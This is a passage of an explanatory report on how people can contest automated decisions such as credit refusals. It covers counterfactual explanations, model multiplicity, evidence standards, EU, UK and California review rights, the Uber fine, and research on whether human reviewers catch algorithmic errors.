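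However, a lender can hide discrimination without any cherry-picking. A search for recourse normally keeps gender and race fixed, so a lender that registers such a search and follows it honestly will never tell a woman that she would have got the loan if she were a man. Giving the main reason for the refusal may not reveal the discrimination either. Huang and Grote argue that people should be able to contest a decision if a change of race alone would have reversed it, even if race was not the main reason.

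They propose letting affected people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. The woman in the example could ask what the model would have decided if she were a man with the same job and income. It would still have rejected her, because she would also need a higher income. She would have to test both changes together and compare the result with what a woman on €28,000 would get. This makes it harder for the lender to choose what she learns, but she needs to know which questions to ask.

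The auditor also has to trust the company's answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows how a company can pass a test for equal approval rates by changing a few of the answers it gives the auditor. A spot check may miss the false answers. If 20 of 1,000 answers are false and the auditor checks 10 at random, the chance of finding at least one false answer is about 18%. With 100 checks, it is about 88%. The paper proposes a protocol that prevents the company from tailoring its changes to the records the auditor is testing.

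A company can also run its real model on a different record from the one the auditor sent, much as the dishonest lender did in the demonstration by Slack and colleagues. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) studies how to train detectors for this kind of substitution, using answers from about 1,050 models. Auditors can also collect decision letters from applicants and send those applicants' records to the company as test cases. If the model has not changed since the letters were sent, its answers should match them.

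## Contestability: the grounds for overturning a decision

Suppose the missed payment on Ana's file belongs to another customer. To get the refusal withdrawn, she needs evidence that it was wrong and a procedure that requires someone to consider it.

Researchers disagree about how much "contestability" should cover. Huang and Grote define it as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, by which they also mean reviewed, corrected or made again. Their account is deliberately narrow and concerns one person and one past decision. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Contestability Loops*, take a broader view, in which contestation is a continuing relationship between the people affected and the people in charge. In their view, a contestable system is open and responsive to disputes throughout its life cycle, so people could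 challenge its aims and data while developers are still designing it and keep challenging it once it is in use.

On the narrow account, Ana can see her file and point out the false entry. On the broad account, she can also ask how the lender matches payments to customers and whether it should deduct four points for a missed payment. Huang and Grote separate these questions because answering them requires different information.

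Information achieves little if nobody has to respond to it. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, says an appeals procedure needs an easy way to file a challenge, reconsideration by an impartial reviewer within a published time limit, and remedies that put things right. The reviewer must have access to the record, and the company must not be able to choose which cases the reviewer hears.

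### Enough for a review, or enough for a reversal

Evidence can be strong enough to start a review but too weak to reverse the decision. Huang and Grote call these two thresholds the triggering standard and the overturn standard. A bank statement showing that Ana paid on time would meet the triggering standard, because it raises a serious possibility of error. If the lender then finds another customer's account number on the missed payment, the evidence meets the overturn standard. Huang and Grote use the triggering standard in their definition, which seems fair because the lender holds most of the records that would settle the matter.

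To work out what evidence for a reversal must show, Freiesleben and colleagues start from what makes a decision correct. A decision is normatively correct if it matches the fact the decision maker cares about, so a lender should approve people who will repay and refuse those who won't. It is epistemically correct if it matches what the person's true features warrant:

approve if p(x) > τ

This is the lender's rule with the same threshold τ, but it uses the true probability p instead of the lender's estimate and the true features x instead of those in the lender's file. A decision is normatively contestable if it fails the first standard and epistemically contestable if it fails the second.

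A decision can be epistemically correct but normatively incorrect. Suppose 80% of people with Ana's features repay their loans, and the lender requires a 90% chance of repayment. Refusing all of them is epistemically correct, but four in five of the refusals are normatively incorrect because those applicants would have repaid.

Freiesleben and colleagues add two weaker kinds of error, which concern people with similar records:

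| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges whether she would repay | Facts the model left out |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision misjudges what her features warrant | Wrong entries on file, or conflicting decisions from equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about some similar record | Counterfactuals or Anchors that conflict with a sound rule of thumb |
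| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some similar record | LIME results that conflict with a sound rule of thumb |

They argue that only the first two justify a reversal. Most models make some errors, so an error about a similar person does not show whether the contested decision was right.

### Why an odd explanation is not enough

People often suspect a mistake because an explanation conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues found a striking case in German credit data. A decision tree refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344, but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. Asking for more money should not help. However, the conflict shows only that the model is wrong about at least one of the two requests. The applicant would like it to be the refusal, but the lender could reply that it should have refused both. (The tree was right about 68%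 of test cases. Approving everyone would have been right about 70%, so the lender would have had other reasons to worry.)

Freiesleben and colleagues construct a counterexample to show that this problem remains even if the rule of thumb is sound. One of its figures is slightly adjusted here. People have a single feature x between 0 and 1, and their chance of repaying equals x. The threshold is 0.5, so the lender should approve people above 0.5 and refuse the rest. But its model estimates the chance as

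p̂(x) = 2x if x is below 0.5, and 2 − 2x otherwise

A lender refuses a woman with x = 0.2 because its model gives her an estimate of 0.4. Her counterfactual explanation is that the lender would have approved her with x = 0.26, where the estimate is 0.52. She objects that people with 0.2 and 0.26 are too similar to receive different decisions. She is right, but her refusal is correct, and the model's mistake is approving applicants with 0.26.

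LIME, which estimates how each feature affects the model's output near a person's record, can show even less. For someone with x = 0.6, it would report that a higher x lowers the model's estimate of the chance of repayment, although a higher x actually makes repayment more likely. The model's estimates near this person are therefore wrong, but it still correctly approves everyone with x between 0.5 and 0.7.

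The Anchors method looks for conditions that settle a model's decision for nearly all similar records. It might report that a model refuses almost everyone who wants a long loan and has a weak current account. An applicant could object that her large savings should be reason enough to approve her. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that this conflict, too, shows only that the model makes an error somewhere among similar records. Their argument is less convincing here, because their counterexample concerns someone her rule about savings does not cover. If a rule without exceptions covers the applicant, then her own refusal is wrong, and she can show this without Anchors. The difficulty is that such rules usually have exceptions, since large savings, for example, may not make up for even larger debts.

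An odd explanation can still be a good reason for a review, so these results are compatible with Huang and Grote's lower standard.

### A wrong entry on the file

Ana's case is strongest if the missed payment is another customer's. Without it, she scores 8 + 3 = 11 and passes. The lender can see that it should reverse the refusal just by applying its own rule to the true facts, without accepting a new principle or a new model.

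Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision is epistemically contestable if the person can show what her true features are, those features change the model's decision, and the model decides correctly when given true features. The lender could deny the last condition only by casting doubt on its own model.

The error must also have changed the decision. If Ana had only $1,000 in savings, correcting the file would raise her score from 5 to 9, but the refusal would stand.

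To find out whether an error mattered, the affected person needs to see the file and learn what the model's output would have been without the error. Freiesleben and colleagues call the ability to learn this what-if access. She chooses a limited number of relevant records, and the decision maker reports the model's output for each.

Access to the file matters because applicants usually know only what they entered themselves. A credit history may contain duplicate entries, an employment status may be out of date, and a court record may belong to someone else with the same name. Calculated figures need checking too. Huang and Grote mention that a bank might use the wrong formula for the debt-to-income ratio. The ratio would then be wrong even if every figure the applicant supplied was right, so the bank should show her the ratio as well.

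### When equally good models disagree

Now suppose that Ana did miss the payment, but that the lender could just as well have chosen another model:

score = 2.5 × income + savings − 3 × missed payments

This model is as accurate as the lender's own and has the same passing score. It gives Ana 10 + 3 − 3 = 10 and approves her. When equally good models give the same person different decisions, researchers call it predictive multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of a crime. This can happen because two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people.

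Freiesleben and colleagues treat multiplicity as a ground for contesting a decision. If the lender has no reason to think its model better than the alternatives, it has no reason to trust the refusal more than the approval. To measure the conflict, they would train many models with the same procedure, varying choices that the developer could equally well have made differently. They then prove that

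chance that the procedure decides wrongly about her ≥ the smaller of the shares that approve and refuse

Suppose 40% of the models approve Ana and 60% refuse her:

| Correct decision | Models that are wrong about her | Her refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 60% | Wrong |
| Refuse | 40% | Right |

In either case, the procedure errs for her at least 40% of the time. This is the error rate before the lender picks a model, not the chance that the refusal Ana has already received is wrong. If refusal is correct, the mistaken models are the ones that would have approved her. The chance that her refusal is wrong depends on how likely it is that she should have been approved in the first place, which the theorem does not address.

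Agreement between models doesn't prove a decision right either. If every model refuses Ana, the theorem guarantees only that the chance of error is at least zero. All the models may have learned the same mistake from the same data.

The 40% does show that the lender's data and methods do not settle her case, so the lender cannot truthfully tell her that the evidence required a refusal. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier research which found that conflicting predictions are most pronounced near the decision threshold and disproportionately affect people from minority groups.

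The measured size of the conflict depends on how the lender trains the models it compares. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose a conflict ratio, which is the smaller of the two shares and runs from 0 to 0.5 (Ana's would be 0.4). They tested ways of estimating it on artificial data. Half the records came from a region where good and bad outcomes were evenly mixed, so the true ratio there was 0.5. When they trained 10,000 models on the same 8,000 records and varied only the settings, the models behaved much alike and the estimates were far too low. The estimates were much closer when they trained only 200 models, each on a different random sample of those records. A lender that varied only the settings could therefore report far more agreement than it should.

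The lender also has to decide which models count as equally good. Frohnapfel and colleagues accepted models up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best one. On US employment data, the best model was right 77.6% of the time, so one that was right 67.6% of the time would have qualified. A lender could fairly object that such a model is not as good as its own.

No one should choose the models with Ana in mind either, because someone who tries enough weights may well find a model that approves her. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want decision makers to draw the models at random, without regard to the affected person's features. The single model that gives Ana 10 points is much weaker evidence than a random sample in which 40% of the models approve her.

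Multiplicity is not always severe. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, used data on about 17,500 releases from prisons in Catalonia, where staff have used a risk assessment tool since 2009. They built many models that score people by adding up points, much as Ana's lender does. Models with similar accuracy agreed about individuals far more often than in the theoretical worst case, even when they weighted the features differently.

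When models do conflict, the lender needs a rule for deciding. A majority vote would refuse Ana by 60 to 40. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk level that any of the models assigns. For a lender, this would mean approving anyone whom at least one equally good model approves. The rule gives people the benefit of the doubt, but it becomes more generous as models are added. If each of 20 models independently had a 10% chance of approving someone, at least one would do so 88% of the time. The number of models matters less if they mostly agree, as they did in Catalonia. Even so, the lender would probably make more bad loans, and a prison service would probably judge a larger number of dangerous people to be safe.

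Another option, the Reconcile algorithm, aims to remove the conflict. It finds groups of people for whom two models give different predictions, then uses the outcomes to correct the model that fits each group worse. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) tested it on five datasets, including German credit data. But even if the corrected models agree, both can still be wrong about Ana.

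The best response depends on why the models disagree. If they put Ana's chance of repaying between 68% and 72% and the threshold is 70%, she is a borderline case. The lender can approve her at little expected cost if loans at the threshold break even. If the estimates range from 30% to 95%, the models provide little basis for judging her, and the lender should look for more information. Multiplicity is therefore a good reason to review a decision but seldom enough to reverse it, because it does not show which decision is correct.

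Equally good models can also refuse the same person based on different features. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this decision-basis multiplicity. One model might refuse Ana mainly for the missed payment and another mainly for low savings. Even if all the models would refuse her, the reason in her letter may depend on an arbitrary choice of model.

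### Evidence the model never used

Suppose instead that the file is accurate and every good model refuses Ana, but a court has awarded her $30,000 in compensation, which will arrive before the loan is due. The model has no feature for court awards, so her score stays at 7, but her chance of repaying is much higher than the lender thought.

Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence. If X is what the model uses and E is the new evidence, then

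P(repay | X) ≤ τ, but P(repay | X, E) > τ

The refusal was right given the features on file but is wrong given everything the lender now knows. Similarly, a student accused of cheating could produce drafts, handwritten notes or the document's version history. New evidence like this is usually as close as anyone can get to showing that a decision is normatively incorrect. Some mistakes can't be proved at the time, such as refusing a loan to someone who would repay it after winning the lottery next year.

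The argument for accepting such evidence is that decisions should take account of everything known. Freiesleben and colleagues support it with a theorem that better-informed decisions are wrong no more often than less-informed ones, provided the probability estimates are perfect. But as stated, the theorem holds only if the threshold for approval is 50%. Suppose a lender approves only applicants with at least a 70% chance of repaying, and 100 applicants each have an 80% chance. The lender approves them all and makes 20 mistakes, because 20 won't repay. If new evidence shows that 50 of them are certain to repay and the other 50 each have a 60% chance, the lender refuses the second group. Thirty of that group would have repaid, so the lender now makes 30 mistakes.

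A threshold of 70% makes sense if a default costs more than twice what a good loan earns, so the lender still saves more by avoiding 20 defaults than it loses by giving up 30 good loans. The argument therefore still holds if we weight mistakes by their cost.

The harder, practical problem is that the lender has no model that includes court awards. Ana therefore has to explain why her award makes a difference, and the result may be a negotiation. The lender also has to bear in mind that applicants will submit only evidence in their favour. Freiesleben and colleagues think decision makers have most reason to listen when their model predicts poorly or is uncertain about the person.

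Evidence can undermine a model's reasoning without showing that its prediction is wrong. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. A counterfactual explanation shows that his diet made the difference, presumably because vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the usual link between diet and fatigue does not apply to him, and he has good grounds for a review. However, thalassemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue, so before overturning the prediction, a doctor would have to consider whether it may be right for a different reason.

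### Discrimination

Even when the prediction is accurate, a decision can be contestable because the decision maker had no right to base the decision on a particular feature. A counterfactual can then be direct evidence, because it describes how the model treats the person, which is the subject of the complaint.

Huang and Grote give the example of Kenji, a job applicant rejected by an employer's model. The smallest change that would have got him hired is another year of experience. He would also have been hired if he were white. The first counterfactual may help him with his next application, but the second gives him grounds to contest this decision, even though it is not the smallest change. A single counterfactual is unlikely to serve both purposes, because recourse depends on features people can change, while discrimination usually involves features they can't.

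Kenji's evidence may justify revoking the decision without entitling him to the job. If the model gave white applicants extra points, the employer could remove those points and rerun the model. Kenji might still fall short, along with some white applicants who had passed, and the corrected score alone would not settle what he is owed.

One true counterfactual does not show that a model discriminates against a whole group, and a model that performs equally well for every group may still discriminate against an individual.

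Testing one feature at a time can miss discrimination. Suppose a model deducts two points from applicants who are not white and two from women, and a woman who is not white is three points short of an interview. Changing only her race or only her gender leaves her one point short, but changing both gets her the interview. Huang and Grote point out that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. Three yes-or-no features have 7 combinations of changes, and ten have 1,023.

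Other cases need evidence from outside the model. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs with employers that used personality tests, and the rejections led to a discrimination lawsuit. A counterfactual could show that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would also need to show that his illness lowered the result but did not affect his work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might not.

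Changing only the applicant's race in a counterfactual will not change the decision if the model does not use race. But the model may use postcodes, which can stand in for race where neighbourhoods are segregated. The applicant would then have to ask for a counterfactual about her postcode and show why it should not count.

### Letting people ask the questions

Huang and Grote propose letting affected people test a limited number of counterfactuals. Kenji could ask whether the decision would have been different if his race were different, and Behm could ask the same about his test result, without waiting for the employer to raise either. This goes further than checking a corrected file, because people could also ask about facts that are not in dispute.

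The limit on the number of questions is meant to stop people from reconstructing the model or inferring sensitive information. Even simple answers reveal a lot. If Ana knows that the income she needs is one of 16 values, spaced $5,000 apart from $45,000 to $120,000, she can find it with four yes-or-no questions by halving the range each time. The same method would tell her how much to borrow from her sister before she applies again. Huang and Grote also worry that already privileged people are better able to use such knowledge, which could increase inequality.

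When people can ask only a few questions, they need to choose them well. They may know their own lives well without knowing which facts matter, just as a patient with headaches may not think to mention a change in routine. Huang and Grote suggest that people could start with their most plausible suspicion or spread their questions across different kinds of features. Decision makers could also publish summaries of the features that matter most. Case workers who know the law, the subject and earlier disputes would probably help most. A case worker who learned of Behm's illness, for example, could suggest asking about the personality test.

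Case workers are expensive, and some critics object that these demands require more explanation than institutions have to give when people make the decisions. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable, but reply that the critics' alternatives, such as having independent institutions approve models, leave individuals with no way to act for themselves. Freiesleben and colleagues are stricter, and question whether a decision maker should automate a decision at all if it can't give people the information they need to contest it.

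Some of this burden is avoidable. A lender could test every combination of protected features in its model and tell applicants which ones would have changed the decision. Running the model on 1,023 altered records takes little computing time, and sharing the results would create little opportunity for gaming because people can rarely change those features. Applicants could then save their questions for facts that only they know. An auditor would still have to check that the lender ran the tests honestly.

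### Disputing the decision maker's own standards

Freiesleben and colleagues judge decisions by the decision maker's own aims and threshold. This is practical because most disputes never reach a court, and a lender can hardly object to a standard it has already accepted. But it leaves the standard itself unexamined. A lender that makes most of its money from late fees might refuse Ana because she would repay on time, and the refusal would be correct by the lender's own standard.

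Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that people can also contest decisions on ethical grounds, but set these aside. A student could argue that using AI in an exam should not count as cheating, or she could object to the threshold. If a school fails everyone whose estimated chance of having cheated is above 90%, nearly one in ten of the students it fails could be innocent, even if every estimate is accurate. An innocent student may be able to clear her name with her drafts, but any student, whether or not she cheated, can argue that no school should accept so high a risk of punishing innocent people.

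Correcting one student's result can't settle an objection like this, because a new threshold would change other students' results. The school needs a way to reconsider the rule. Abiri proposes that people be able to petition for changes, that decision makers regularly review recurring problems in appeals, and that a public register show which appeals led to new rules.

Abiri also argues that an appeals process can help a company apply its rules more fairly, but cannot give the company the authority to make rules for the public. Where those rules have serious consequences, Abiri wants bodies the public already recognises, such as legislatures and government agencies, to adopt them or supervise the industry codes that contain them. Ana could then ask a regulator, and not only the lender that refused her, whether lenders may count a single missed payment so heavily.

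## The legal right to human review, and when a review is real

Ana can show that the missed payment belongs to another customer, but this helps only if someone at the lender has to look at her evidence. US law entitles her to the reasons for the refusal and lets her dispute a false credit record, but it does not give her the right to have a person reconsider the loan. European law may give her that right, depending on how the lender made the decision.

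### Decisions made by a machine alone

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. The regulation gives the refusal of an online loan application as an example. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, she has the right to have a person intervene, to give her side and to contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide its own safeguards.

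Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to information. If Ana lived in the EU and a lender automatically refused her a loan, she could ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences for her.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so if an employee takes a real part in the refusal, Ana loses the right to contest it under that article. She therefore has more rights when the decision is fully automated than when a clerk makes it by relying heavily on a machine. This gives lenders a reason to involve a person, and to spend as little as possible on doing so.

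The EU Court of Justice closed one version of this loophole in the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA declined to reveal how it weighted the information behind the score, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. Without this ruling, only the bank would have had a duty to explain the score, and it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court did not say how strongly a bank must rely on a score before the rule applies.

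In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on February 27, 2025, the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a formula nor a description of every step is enough. If a company says the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

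The court also suggested that it could be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. But the court linked the right to an explanation with the right to contest a decision, and a counterfactual that left out Ana's false missed payment would not help her do that.

Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to PPC Land's trade press report *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the package would turn the article from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also let companies fully automate decisions that a person could have made. The member states agreed on their position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital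 rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

### Newer laws

Later laws differ in whether they cover decisions that a person helped make and whether they offer a review or only an explanation.

| Law | Decisions covered | What triggers the right | What the person can get |
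|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on systems from most of a list of high-risk uses, including credit scoring and hiring | A legal or similarly significant effect that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | No meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest |
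| California privacy regulations | Significant decisions by larger businesses, for example about jobs or housing | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Notice, information on request and, usually, either an opt-out or an appeal to a person |

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers decisions in which a person had the last word, so a lender cannot avoid it by having a clerk approve each refusal. Human involvement also makes no difference to whether a system is high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines, which consider only its intended purpose, according to Kowalski (2026) in *AI Act*. However, a developer can conclude from its own assessment that a system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work. Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation, but not to a review. Stanciu (2025), in *Zwischen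 Innovation und Verantwortung*, calls it the only right the act gives them.

It is also unclear when people can start using Article 86. The act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended it, did not give Article 86 a new date. But the amendment postponed three sections of the act to December 2, 2027 for the systems on the list. Those sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so it arguably cannot operate until those rules apply.

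Under a transitional rule, if a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed date, the act applies to the organisations that supply or use it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This rule covers every listed system now in use. Someone refused a loan in December 2026 would therefore have a weak claim to an explanation under Article 86, and a lender that has not significantly changed its system's design might not have to give one even in 2028. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change.

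The UK has loosened its restrictions on automated decisions while keeping the right to challenge them. Since February 5, 2026, an organisation there no longer needs to fit one of the EU's three exceptions unless it uses sensitive data, such as health records, but it must provide the safeguards in the table. The UK also added the word "meaningful" to the statute, so a token check by an employee does not exempt a decision from the rules.

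California's privacy regulations go further and define what the person must do. Human involvement counts only if someone knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such systems have until January 1, 2027 to comply. The governor also signed SB 947, a law on automated decisions about workers, on September 30, 2026. Colorado's first law on automated decisions, from 2024, included a right to appeal with human review "if technically feasible", but legislators postponed it in 2025, before it took effect. That qualification weakens any such law, because the organisation that would pay for the review is also the first to judge whether it is feasible.

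### The Uber fine

The largest penalty so far for automated decisions is a fine of about €825 million against Uber for automatically suspending drivers' accounts. The Dutch Data Protection Authority decided on the fine on August 17, 2026, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The authority confirmed the decision four days later. The case began in France, where the human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained on behalf of 171 drivers. The Dutch authority took it over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

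The decision covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. Drivers with low customer ratings also lost access temporarily, and permanently if their ratings stayed low.

The authority had to establish that these decisions significantly affected drivers and that no person had taken part in them. The first point was fairly easy to establish, because a driver without an account cannot work through Uber. On the second, *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French data protection authority, reports a finding of "complete absence of human intervention". The case therefore does not settle how thorough a review must be.

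The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists as a separate violation that Uber did not tell drivers enough about the automated decisions. Without that information, a driver may assume that a person has already looked at the case and see little reason to ask for a human review. PPC Land reports that, in a survey by the Dutch authority, almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could ask for a person to step in.

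Uber has appealed the decision, and no court has made a final ruling. The company told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also said that its policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions. It considers the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes drivers whom its systems temporarily suspended for suspected fraud. The European Data Protection Board says that Uber has since stopped the violations.

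For permanent deactivations, the two sides disagree about whether a person reviewed the case at all, which is a question of fact. For temporary suspensions, they disagree about the law. Uber's reported defence is that the suspensions were short, and a court may have to decide when the loss of a few days' income becomes significant. The possibility of ongoing fraud may justify suspending an account immediately, but someone should then review the evidence within hours.

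An earlier Dutch case dealt more directly with token review. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's closure of drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had examined the cases, but the court treated the decisions as automated because Uber had not shown that the staff's role was more than symbolic.

The fine has not restored anyone's lost income. The Swiss digital rights group PersonalData.io is preparing a group claim for compensation, more than six years after the earliest date on which a driver in the Dutch case could have lost an account. The group had earlier helped the drivers request data about the decisions, which eventually led to the investigation. Such requests may become harder. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the Digital Omnibus would weaken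 the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

### What a meaningful review requires

A human review is meaningful when a person reconsiders the decision with the information, time and authority to change it. European data protection authorities have used a similar test since 2018, under which the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority's 2025 draft guidance adds that reviewers must use their authority when a case calls for it.

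Suppose the reviewer at Ana's lender has the authority to approve anyone but sees only her score of 7 and the passing score of 10. The reviewer can check only whether 7 is less than 10. The false missed payment is hidden inside the score, so the reviewer can't use that authority to correct the error without seeing Ana's file. The reviewer also needs Ana's evidence, because the file alone looks consistent.

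A reviewer could have the whole file and full authority but only thirty seconds per case, or about 900 cases in a working day. That might be enough for Ana's complaint if the software shows the account number on the missed payment next to hers. It would not be enough to judge whether a court award of $30,000 makes her likely to repay. The time a review needs depends on the objection, so a fixed minimum would be too long for some cases and far too short for others. A lender could instead sort appeals by type and let reviewers set difficult ones aside for a longer review.

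Another lender gives its reviewers enough time but makes them justify every departure from the model. If confirming a refusal takes one minute and reversing it takes twenty, a reviewer who uses her authority to reverse refusals will look less productive to a manager who counts closed cases. The lender is right to ask for reasons, because it should know why its staff approve people whom the model would refuse, but it asks for them only when a reviewer disagrees with the model. Requiring a short reason for either decision would remove much of the pressure to confirm refusals. It would also mean that a reviewer had to read Ana's bank statement in order to explain why it did not persuade her.

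The hardest case is when an employee formally adopts the machine's result. She reads the score and signs the refusal, though in theory she could have decided otherwise. Under *SCHUFA*, the score still counts as the decision if the lender draws strongly on it. But she may have examined the file carefully and agreed with the model, and no one can tell from a single signed refusal whether she did.

Reversal rates over many cases can help show whether reviews are real. Suppose 5% of appealed refusals contain an error, and a careful reviewer would find half of these errors. She would then reverse 2.5% of the refusals on average, and the chance that she would reverse none of 200 is 0.975²⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A department with no reversals in 200 appeals therefore probably has either few errors to find or reviewers who are not looking for them. An auditor can find out which by secretly adding cases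 with known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### Whether reviewers catch errors

In experiments, people often follow a machine's bad advice. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured the same candidates up to 90% of the time. The participants were not professional recruiters, and they were not reviewing appeals, so they had no particular reason to expect a mistake.

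Expertise helps reviewers catch AI errors, but less than one might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The table shows the share of scans the radiologists rated correctly.

| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
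| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All of them had the scan, so they had the information they needed. But when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group got more than half of the scans wrong.

These results do not show that people trust machines more than they trust other people. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert. It reports three Dutch experiments with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last with civil servants. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. A reviewer may defer as readily to a colleague's earlier decision, so replacing the model with a clerk would not solve the problem.

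Reviewers can also make decisions worse by disagreeing. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied US judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. Compared with the other judges, they seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm did not have and to react less to striking events.

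*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, found results more favourable to judges. Giving a judge an algorithm's recommendations did not significantly improve decisions about cash bail, but letting the algorithm decide alone would have made them worse. The two studies differ in their courts and methods, so neither gives a general measure of the value of human judgement.

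The most encouraging evidence comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff did not know about the fault, but they knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records, so they had something to compare the score with.

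This fits the bail study, since in both cases people improved on the machine when they had relevant information it lacked. An appeal should therefore be a better setting for review than routine supervision, because the reviewer knows that someone disputes the decision and the affected person may have supplied evidence the model never used. Reviewers lose this advantage if the lender withholds that evidence or gives them no time to read it.

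It also matters when the reviewer sees the AI system's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways of making people think before they accept a suggestion, such as having them decide before they see it. Among 199 participants, these methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. People liked the most effective designs least. Similarly, participants in Upadhyay and colleagues' study preferred letters that helped them no more than the others. Ana's reviewer could look at her file and bank statement and write down a provisional answer before seeing the score.

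### Does a right to review excuse bad systems?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. They let agencies use risky algorithms as long as a person oversees them, but the evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably. The requirement therefore gives false reassurance and makes it easier to adopt a faulty system. When something goes wrong, the agency and the developer can blame the employee who failed to catch the error.

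Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before using it. They would have to show that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works in tests. The public would then have a say in whether to approve it.

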